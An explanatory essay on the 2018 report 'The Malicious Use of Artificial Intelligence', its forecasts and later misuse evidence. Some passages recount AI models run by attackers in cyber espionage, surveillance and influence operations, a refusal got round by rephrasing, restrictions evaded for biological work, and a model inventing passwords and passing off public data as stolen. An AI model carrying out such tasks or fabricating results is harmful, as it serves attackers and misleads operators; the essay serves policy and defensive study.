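# The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence: the 2018 report, its forecasts and its influence

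## How the report was made and how its argument works

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is a 100-page report on how criminals, terrorists and states might use artificial intelligence (AI) to harm others, and what researchers and policymakers could do about it. It came out in February 2018. Machine learning software, which learns from data, had recently beaten the best human players at Go and begun to imitate faces and voices. The report has 26 authors from 14 institutions. The lead authors were Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Others worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory; the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group; and the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank.

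The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was a multidisciplinary research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, a date also given in the journalist Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The Cambridge centre studies dangers that could wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation.

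### The workshop

The report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which the two institutes held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017 together with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Brundage and Avin chaired it. *Bad actors and AI*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's notice of the event, lists the topics as automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous weapons, and the politics of owning and regulating advanced AI. The organisers invited specialists in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The published list has 36 participants, most of them from universities, AI companies, think tanks and charities. None is listed as affiliated with a police force or government agency, which is a gap in a project about crime and terrorism.

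The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, with attention to risks that others had neglected. In the afternoon, participants split into groups to discuss kinds of attack and then defences. Everyone spoke under Chatham House rules, so people could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. A smaller group returned on the second day and agreed that the field needed a research agenda. They also voted on which countermeasures looked both useful and tractable, and the vote set the focus for the writing.

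Brundage, Avin and their colleagues then wrote a draft and sent it to all the participants and to other experts. Sixteen of the 26 authors had been at the workshop, and ten joined afterwards. The authors say that they could not capture every participant's perspective and that they still disagreed among themselves on many points. They expected most of these disagreements to last until there was data from real attacks and defences, but they did not see this as a reason to delay precautions. They called the work exploratory and meant it more to identify measures worth studying than to propose specific rules.

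### What counts as malicious use

The report defines malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Someone must intend harm, either by using an AI system or by tampering with someone else's. The definition therefore excludes accidents, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and the dangers that arise when developers race each other and neglect safety.

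The report is equally strict about time. It covers only technology that existed in early 2018, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, by early 2023. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, took this restriction as a sign of urgency. The University of Cambridge's launch announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, uses a longer period. It refers to the coming decade, and in it Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author who then ran the Cambridge centre, talks of the next five to ten years.

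In *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a lecture given a few days after the report was published, Avin (2018) drew a grid with accident and malicious use along one side and near term and long term along the other. He placed the new report in the near-term malicious square. He put a sad face in the long-term malicious square instead of the publications he listed in the others.

Some people at the workshop thought that the biggest threat from AI was the concentration of power in the organisations that would run it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* records this view but excludes the threat from its scope because it is systemic.

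### Six properties and three changes

The argument starts from six properties of AI. AI is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or an intruder exploit them. AI systems are also commonly efficient and scalable. The report calls a system efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Face recognition is both, since one program can watch many cameras for much less than the wages of the analysts it replaces. The definition of efficiency covers only trained systems, and the report noted that people still needed far less data than machines to learn a task.

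AI systems can exceed human abilities, as they already had at chess and Go, and according to the report there was no apparent reason in principle why human performance should be the ceiling elsewhere. They can also increase anonymity and psychological distance. For example, an assassin who sends an autonomous weapon need not be present or look at the victim. AI advances spread quickly because researchers publish openly and others often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. Finally, AI systems have unresolved vulnerabilities. An attacker can poison the data a system learns from, or craft an adversarial example, an input altered so that the system misreads it while a person would notice nothing odd.

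From these properties the authors derive three changes. Existing threats expand, new threats appear, and the typical character of threats shifts.

| Property | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Dual-use | The whole argument: researchers cannot easily produce only the harmless half of a capability |
| Efficient and scalable | Existing threats expand, because more people can afford an attack, repeat it more often and aim it at more targets; typical attacks become more effective and more finely targeted |
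| Can exceed humans | New threats appear, such as convincing imitation of a voice or control of every drone in a swarm; typical attacks become more effective |
| Increases anonymity and psychological distance | Existing threats expand, because more people are willing to attack; typical attacks become harder to attribute |
| Diffuses fast | Existing threats expand, because more people get hold of the means |
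| Has unresolved vulnerabilities | New threats appear against AI systems themselves; such attacks become typical as AI spreads |

Most of these links are straightforward. If an attack costs less, for example, more people can afford it. The link from psychological distance to willingness is less certain. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* notes that military drone operators, who still watch their targets and pull the trigger, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, and argues that full automation would remove this burden. That may be right, but the operators' stress also shows that physical distance alone had not made killing easy, and the report offers no evidence about how many would-be attackers such feelings now hold back.

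In the vulnerability argument, unlike the others, the defender's own choices create the opening for attack. A doctored stop sign can crash a self-driving car only once such cars are on the road. If one server controls many robots, or many identical robots receive the same doctored input, a single attack can make them all fail at once. The report also acknowledges that AI is not the only cause. The Islamic State's aerial attacks, its example of an expanding physical threat, had become possible because hobby drones were cheap.

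### The trade-off between scale and effectiveness

The claim that attacks will become both more effective and more common rests on an older idea in security economics. Attackers have usually had to choose between many weak attacks that take little effort and a few effective ones that take much more. Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to extract money or information, is an example. Bulk phishing sends everybody the same text and relies on a tiny fraction of recipients falling for it. Spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient, which works much better but takes skilled labour, because someone has to pick the target, study the target's friends and colleagues, and write something plausible.

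The report takes this trade-off from Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), which uses it to explain why most internet users come to little harm even though they neglect basic precautions. An attacker who spends effort on each victim reaches far fewer people, so must find victims of well above average value. Such victims are rare, since by Herley's figure fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Everyone else is safe from targeted attacks because attacking them is not worth the effort. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) adds that a mass attack must be profitable on average, not just in lucky cases. A dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

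A small calculation, using illustrative numbers that do not come from the 2018 report, shows how automation affects this protection. An attack is profitable if the victim is worth more to the attacker than the cost per message divided by the success rate.

| Method | Cost per message | Success rate | Victim must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk phishing | $0.001 | 0.01% | $10 |
| Tailoring by hand | $40 | 20% | $200 |
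| Automated tailoring | $0.10 | 20% | $0.50 |
| Automated tailoring, with a filter | $0.10 | 0.2% | $50 |

Without a filter, the automated attacker no longer has to choose between reach and effect, succeeding as often as the skilled attacker while still targeting people whom even the bulk phisher would ignore. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 messages that would have worked raises the minimum a victim must be worth for an attack to be profitable from 50 cents to $50, five times the minimum for unfiltered bulk phishing. Sending more messages does not help the attacker, since each one still costs ten cents and succeeds one time in 500. But victims worth more than $50 are still profitable targets. Against a victim worth $100, a filtered automated message makes an average profit of ten cents, about eleven times that of an unfiltered bulk message.

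The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence predicts all three changes only "absent the development of adequate defenses", because the properties of AI make attacks cheaper but don't settle whether they do more damage. That also depends on how often the attacks succeed, which is partly up to the defenders.

Later measurements support the report's argument about cost. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. The click rate was 12% for a fairly generic email and 54% both for emails by human experts and for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself. Researching and writing one such email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated version cost about five cents, including a cent for the sending domain. *Context-Aware Spear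 Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a tailored email at $0.002 to $0.004.

In their profit model, Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful phish, a figure borrowed from marketing, and that each success brings in $136. They allow half an hour for an expert's email and one minute for an automated one. If the phisher's time is worth an average US wage, each victim would have to yield roughly $1,360 for the expert to break even, but only $50 with the tool. At $136 per victim, automation therefore makes phishing profitable when it would otherwise lose money. At the lowest conversion rate they tried, 0.6%, the American phisher would earn more in an ordinary job even with the tool. The click rates also call for some caution because each group had about 25 people, recruited around universities, who had told the researchers their field of work and were expecting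 marketing emails.

The same experiment suggests that language models can also help defenders. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model of the time, to judge 363 phishing emails, and it flagged 97.25% of them. It wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but that sample is far too small to show how often it would do so in a working inbox. In the illustrative example, a filter that caught the same share of phishing emails would raise the automated attacker's threshold from 50 cents to about $18.

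The same reasoning applies beyond email. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the trade-off as one between breadth and depth. They value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a way to exploit it. Ordinary ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, treats everyone alike because studying each victim's files by hand would cost too much. A language model can read the files and look for whatever that person would pay to keep private. Carlini and colleagues tried this on half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. The model found over 600 passwords, twice as many as a conventional scanning tool, with fewer false alarms, but it cost $60 to $100 to run, against $1.50 for the scanner. They concluded that some of their attacks were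 still too expensive for wide use in 2025 but would become affordable as models got cheaper.

### Who can defend themselves

The report's last analytical chapter considers the balance between attackers and defenders in the medium term, a period beginning five or more years after publication, when malicious uses of AI and defences against them are both common but still involve people. The authors decline to predict which side will win. AI's efficiency and scalability help defenders too, as spam filters had already shown, and much easy defensive work remained undone, such as software companies using AI to find their own flaws before criminals did. The authors argue that defences are likely to prevail where the solution is visible, needs little new coordination and suits the existing incentives of those who must act.

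Where those conditions hold, defenders may be better off than the sheer number of attacks suggests. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a target behind *n* independent defences, each of which fails against a given attempt with probability *p*. An attempt gets through only if all of them fail, so the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

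L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

When that chance is small, N is roughly L / p^n, so the number of attempts an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of defences. With ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attackers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach between them. Ten times as many attackers would require only about three more defences. Lohn also considers attackers who learn from failure and never have to break the same defence twice. The layers mainly delay these attackers, and the defender must catch them before they break the last one. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detection at every attempt, there is less than a 5% chance that any of 100,000 such attackers succeeds.

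The model assumes that defences fail independently and that somebody can afford 15 of them, as a bank can. A person reading a message on a phone often has only a spam filter and their own judgment. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that people will be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking. The report argues this only briefly, but the reasons are easy to see. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every copy, whereas people have to learn caution one at a time, and most remained open to simple attacks after decades of warnings. Even cybersecurity experts fall for well-aimed spear phishing. A filter can help with email by finding a suspicious link or sender, but there is less for it to detect in a phone call in a familiar voice or an ordinary-looking political message.

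Protection is also uneven. Governments and large corporations have the most to lose and will buy defences as soon as they work, so *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* judged the largest attacks, such as one on a facility holding weapons of mass destruction, to be the least likely. Most potential victims are individuals, small businesses, poorer states, and companies slow to adopt new technology. They cannot build defences and often cannot judge them, so someone else has to put protection into products they already use or offer it very cheaply. General defences suit this better than narrow ones, because if every attack needs its own remedy, somebody has to keep paying for new remedies.

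The people who are harmed are often not the ones who could prevent the harm. Someone whose data leaks from a company's servers cannot secure those servers, and the owner of a website knocked offline by a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) did not sell the badly protected cameras that make it up. The report therefore suggested that regulation might be needed to make those who can prevent harm bear its cost. Without such regulation, it looked mainly to the technology giants for protection, with some help from non-profits such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It acknowledged that relying on the giants would tie customers to them and further concentrate data and power. Some workshop participants had ranked that concentration as the greatest danger, but it fell outside the report's scope.

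## What the report forecast in three domains, and what happened

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* has two chapters on what attackers might do. The first lists possible attacks and tells four of them as short stories: criminals steal the password to a security robot, ransomware spreads around the world, a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills a finance minister, and police detain a man because software predicts he will cause unrest. The second explains what AI might change in digital, physical and political security. Neither gives probabilities. The report says that the scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", that some might not be technically possible within five years, and that others were already happening on a small scale. They therefore can't be scored like weather forecasts, but they can still be compared with what happened and roughly when.

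The forecasts can be checked at February 2023, when the report's own five-year window ended, and at late 2026, which falls within the "next five to ten years" that Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned at the launch. There is far more evidence for the later date, mainly because AI companies have begun to publish accounts of how people misuse their products. The most detailed come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic can read what attackers asked its models to do, which outsiders cannot, but it sees only its own users and picks the cases it finds most notable. Its accounts are therefore better evidence that a kind of misuse exists than of how common it is. Two of the 2018 report's authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, also helped found the company.

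### Digital security

In early 2018 the authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, only of experiments by security researchers. They cautioned that a phishing campaign or a botnet may look the same from outside whether people, simple scripts or learning systems run it. This makes it hard to say whether attackers began using AI within a year, as 62% of respondents had expected in a survey of people attending Black Hat, a security conference.

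Automated spear phishing was the best-supported of the digital forecasts. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tweets tailored to each recipient's interests, and many recipients clicked on the links. By February 2023, when the five-year forecast period ended, ChatGPT had been available for three months and anyone could produce fluent text in many languages. AI could by then beat bulk phishing, but not a skilled human attacker. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), published six months later, compared emails by GPT-4, a newer model, with emails that people designed using a set of rules for exploiting mental habits. GPT-4's emails drew clicks from 30–44% of recipients, compared with 69–79% for the human-designed emails and 19–28% for generic phishing.

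The gap had closed by late 2024, when automated and expert emails did equally well in an experiment by Heiding and colleagues. Their tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of the participants, and letting a person correct its work raised the click rate only from 54% to 56%. The groups were small, however, so each rate has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points either way. The tasks also differed, because the experts wrote a single invitation to a research project that would suit everyone in their group, while the tool wrote to each person individually. The result shows that automated tailoring works, but not that a model writes better than an expert who knows as much about the victim.

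Click rates in an ordinary workplace can be much lower. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested messages inside a large organisation, and only about 10% of the 702 people who got a human-written email clicked. AI-written emails did about as well overall. For one of the three types of message, the AI version got nearly twice as many clicks (40 from 227 people, against 22 from 225), but almost the same number of people went on to enter their data (15 against 12). A message that takes little effort to produce can also get details of the recipient's work wrong. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) makes this point and tests how convincing messages seem with four levels of workplace detail, though it asked people what they would do and did not observe their behaviour.

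None of these experiments measures how much real phishing is due to AI. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that reported phishing cases rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. Capable language models reached the public only near the end of that period, so they could have caused little of the rise.

The forecasts about hacking took longer to come true. The 2018 report forecast that AI would help attackers choose targets, evade detection and respond to defenders' actions, and that it would eventually outperform people, "though perhaps not for some time". Nothing on that scale was on the public record by February 2023. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation detected in September 2025 that the company believed to be the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention.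 Anthropic attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. The model did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as stolen secrets.

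Such mistakes still seemed a serious limit in February 2026. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by international experts, found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors.

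Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attackers who had got further. One suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and collected login credentials for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. A lone, politically motivated attacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a searchable site exposing people linked to a political movement. A third operation, which Anthropic connects to Russian espionage, used agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it. The 2018 report had forecast something very similar, that attackers would use AI to produce variants of their code until one got past the defences.

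These cases don't fully contradict the February assessment. People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and turned it into money. In several of the most damaging break-ins, a person directed every step. The attacks were also of familiar kinds, though an individual or a small group could run more of them at once than before. Anthropic likewise found, in an analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, that the most dangerous users no longer stood out by their skill but by how well they coordinated their tools.

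This is also relevant to the 2018 report's forecast that attacks would become harder to attribute. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an operation, but Anthropic says they no longer can. However, someone who attacks through a company's model leaves a record with that company, and Anthropic used such records to trace the operations it describes. The forecast did not account for these records, which help only when attackers use models that somebody else runs.

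### Finding flaws in software

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would speed up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of code that exploits them. Its starting point was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated hacking systems that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in 2016. The winner did poorly when it later competed against human experts.

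Ten years later, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) weighs the public evidence and treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better.

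The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, heavily audited software that several AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, by contrast, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

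Benchmarks and source code also differ from a network that people are monitoring. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview succeeded in three out of ten attempts at a simulation that no other model had completed. But the institute could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, the journalist Quinn reported.

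In the 2018 report's ransomware story, large companies use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, and criminals get the same methods a year or two later. Well-maintained computers mostly survive the attacks, but older phones and household devices do not. Large companies now use AI this way, but up to August 2026 Anthropic found no attacks that used its Mythos-class models. The criminals it caught had used weaker models.

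### Physical security

The physical forecasts were based on robots that anyone could buy. The Islamic State and Hamas had already attacked with drones flown by people, and software for recognising faces, planning routes and coordinating swarms was freely available. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* forecast that terrorists would turn commercial drones and vehicles into weapons, that one person would launch many armed drones at once, and that swarms would coordinate faster than people could direct them. It also predicted that attacks would increasingly outpace defences. Google can filter email for all its users, but a physical attack can happen anywhere, and radar, nets and lasers protect only the places where somebody has paid to install them.

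The first part of this forecast came true quickly, with little use of AI. In August 2018, drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas while President Nicolás Maduro was speaking. By February 2023, both armies in Ukraine were using cheap commercial drones on a large scale. People flew most of these drones, so the events confirm the claim about cheap hardware but provide little evidence about autonomy.

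There is much stronger evidence that states and their suppliers used AI for military purposes in 2025 and 2026 than that small groups did. Anthropic says that a researcher in China linked to the army's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and that the researcher changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan partway through the work. The Russian espionage group mentioned above copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. AI helped with preparation for war in both cases, but neither case shows how an autonomous weapon performs in battle.

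Two other cases come closer to what the 2018 report warned about. A team in Russia, apparently freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones that could pick out targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They trained the software on combat footage from Ukraine. They had loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards but tested the swarm only in simulation. The team claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not confirm. In northern Yemen, a cell was working on a guided rocket and on a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. The cell test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. A lone terrorist is unlikely to attempt a missile of that range, so the cell may be better classed with states and armed movements.

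None of Anthropic's six weapons cases includes a completed attack. By late 2026, small groups were trying to build autonomous weapons, but there was little public evidence for the forecast that such groups would use these weapons to cause large-scale harm. The predicted gap between attack and defence is even harder to judge, because attacks that police foil or that nobody attempts leave few traces.

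In the 2018 report's scenarios, the AI was mostly inside the weapon, recognising a face or steering a drone. In the Yemeni and Russian cases, a general-purpose model also did the job of a team of software engineers. The report had suggested controlling robots through their makers, since one company, DJI, then held about 70% of the consumer drone market. Such controls would do little to stop people who assemble weapons from ordinary electronics and lack only the programmers.

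### Political security

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* forecast that AI would make surveillance cheaper for authoritarian governments and point officials to the individuals most worth watching. According to the report, many of these governments could already collect data on most of their citizens, but using it cost too much because people had to read, watch or listen to it.

Anthropic's cases from 2026 closely match this forecast. A single Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious groups used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once needed many teams of analysts. In Iran, a unit linked to the security services had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards on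 all three national mobile networks. The system can write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the court-order check removed from that function. Anthropic closed the account, but the system was unaffected because it runs on the agency's own computers with another model.

Claude's built-in refusals were only a partial obstacle. In one Chinese case, it declined to write a report on potential troublemakers, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens for the police to "control". This resembles the 2018 story of the man detained on a prediction, although Anthropic does not know what happened to the ten. Its evidence shows that surveillance became cheaper and reached further, but not how many more people were arrested or silenced as a result.

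There is less evidence for the earlier date. In February 2023, as the five-year window closed, the journalism network Forbidden Stories published an investigation of a surveillance product from S2T, a company that open sources describe as Israeli-Singaporean. The product's brochure advertised fake accounts for getting into private chat groups. Three years later, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, background and political leaning, apparently on behalf of the same company. A market for such tools therefore existed by the end of the five-year window, and language models later took over part of the work.

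Forged media and propaganda can succeed in three separate ways: someone can make the material, people can see it, and it can change their minds. In this domain, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mostly covered the first. It forecast highly realistic videos of leaders making inflammatory remarks, and messages personalised for voters in swing districts. In March 2022, within the report's forecast period, a forged video appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly denied it. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won easily, which suggests that a convincing forgery need not decide an election, though the call may still have persuaded some voters.

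The production of text has grown much as the report forecast. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, changing its political position to suit each client. In Bangladesh, one person generated at least 1,500 false headlines for rural voters. A commercial platform aimed at Malaysia ran about a thousand fake accounts. It used census data and millions of voter records to design messages about race, religion and royalty for all 222 constituencies, extending the report's swing-district scenario to the whole country.

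Most of the content in Anthropic's nine influence cases drew little or no genuine engagement. The French network's articles hardly travelled beyond its own sites and accounts, and the Malaysian platform's high viewing figures came from its own dashboard. The operations that reached real audiences already had a way to do so. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian operator used Claude to write material for a radio station that broadcast it daily. These cases may understate the danger, because Anthropic catches some campaigns before they can build a following, and Claude does not make images or video. Even so, being able to produce text easily does not appear to be enough to attract an audience.

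In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report by the security company SOCRadar. The summary adds that real influence operations using AI are documented but not yet widespread. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read the message, whereas a propagandist first has to get people's attention. The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence also warned that forgeries would let guilty people dismiss genuine recordings and would erode trust in general. Counts of views and clicks cannot show whether that has happened.

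### What the three domains left out

Late in 2017, while *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was being written, people began using face-swapping software to put other people's faces into pornographic videos. The word "deepfake" comes from these videos. The report discusses them as an early sign that the public might stop believing what it sees, and as an example of websites' power to limit a technique. It does not discuss the harm to the people whose faces were used, although its definition of malicious use covers attacks on individuals. Because it classed forgery under political security, it considered voters and politicians as the victims. Sexual images made without consent have since become increasingly common and mainly affect women and girls, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. One study cited there found that 19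 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialise in undressing women.

The larger omission from the 2018 report's list of threats is an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen for a biological weapon. The report mentions biology several times, but as a field to learn from, because biologists had long debated which dangerous results to publish. The omission is understandable given the report's five-year limit, since in 2018 it was hard to foresee a program that could answer a scientist's questions about almost any experiment.

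In 2025, several companies released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, AAP reports. Anthropic was still confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully assist an expert. In its September 2026 account, the company no longer gives that assurance for its newest models, and it describes five cases of worrying biological work. In one, a group sought help with research that could make a virus more dangerous. In another, a researcher was redesigning toxins for a national programme. The users in all five cases had got around Anthropic's restrictions on where its models may be used.

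Those involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientist doing it may not know which. In the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that models can produce laboratory instructions and help when experiments go wrong, but that the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon leave substantial uncertainty about the risk.

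## The recommendations and the case for rethinking openness

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* makes four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and speak up when they foresee harm. The field should borrow good practices from areas that have dealt with such problems for longer, such as computer security. A wider range of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, national security experts and the general public.

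The first two recommendations respond to a vicious circle that worried people at the workshop. Policymakers who don't understand the technology may write bad rules. Researchers avoid the subject because they fear for their field's reputation and funding, so policymakers learn nothing from them. The authors also asked policymakers not to hinder research unless the benefits of doing so justified it.

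Few people would object to any of this. The more contestable ideas come under four priority areas for research: learning from cybersecurity, exploring different models of openness, promoting a culture of responsibility, and developing technological and policy solutions. The authors mostly ask questions in these areas because they thought highly specific proposals might prove unworkable. As a warning, they pointed to governments' attempts to control cryptography through export rules. Like AI, encryption consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, has many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. The authors thought governments might try to control AI the same way by default, and advised them to avoid doing so or to proceed very cautiously.

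### How openness lowers the skill needed

A diagram in the report's appendix relates how openly researchers publish a result to the skill needed to reproduce it. Publication can range from a vague description of the achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of the program), to the source code, the trained model and tutorials. The more researchers share, the less skill and computing power others need to use the result, whether they are students, start-ups or criminals.

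The diagram is a sketch without measurements. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) make it more precise in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* by asking who gains from each kind of disclosure. Dafoe also co-wrote the 2018 report. A new idea mainly helps experts who had almost reached it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one. Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

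*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* similarly expected determined, well-funded attackers to get hold of restricted code through espionage, but thought a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable attackers.

The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence also qualifies its case for rethinking openness. Openness lets researchers build on each other's work and apply new findings in many fields, and restrictions slow this down. The report also says that companies should not use fears of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, so anyone who withholds a result for security reasons should explain those reasons publicly. It took as its model the debate among biologists about experiments that make organisms more dangerous in order to study them.

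### Assessing risk before publication

Pre-publication risk assessment means judging what harm a result could enable before deciding how much of it to publish. Computer security researchers do this when they publish a proof of concept instead of a working attack. The 2018 report described possible institutions that would hold back an AI result until safeguards were ready, while the researchers kept the credit for discovering it first. It also raised the possibility that such assessments would be premature, since nobody yet knew which research mattered most for security.

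OpenAI tried something similar a year later with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abusive posts. It released only a much smaller version, about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

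The announcement does not name the 2018 report, but Brundage, Clark and Amodei co-wrote both. Howard (2019) writes in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the report's lead author was "heavily involved" in the decision. This decision is more clearly connected to the report than any other later practice that resembles its three proposals on openness.

In May, OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 about a quarter of the full size and gave larger versions to selected partners. It released a half-size version in August and the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). The pauses gave OpenAI and its partners time for research. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the half-size model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.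 OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but judged this too low for the detector to be used alone.

Suppose, for example, that 1% of the posts on a website are machine-written, and that a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of human posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495.

By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, perhaps because the delay had helped, because the model was too weak to be worth misusing, or because OpenAI hadn't noticed the misuse. The delay did much less to limit access once others caught up. By August, OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated the model, and two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Other groups released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule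 anyway, to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

Howard estimated that training such a model would cost about $100,000. A foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but many small organisations that might study or counter the model could not. He valued the few months of warning and remained undecided about whether OpenAI should release the model. Much of the academic reaction was more hostile, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity.

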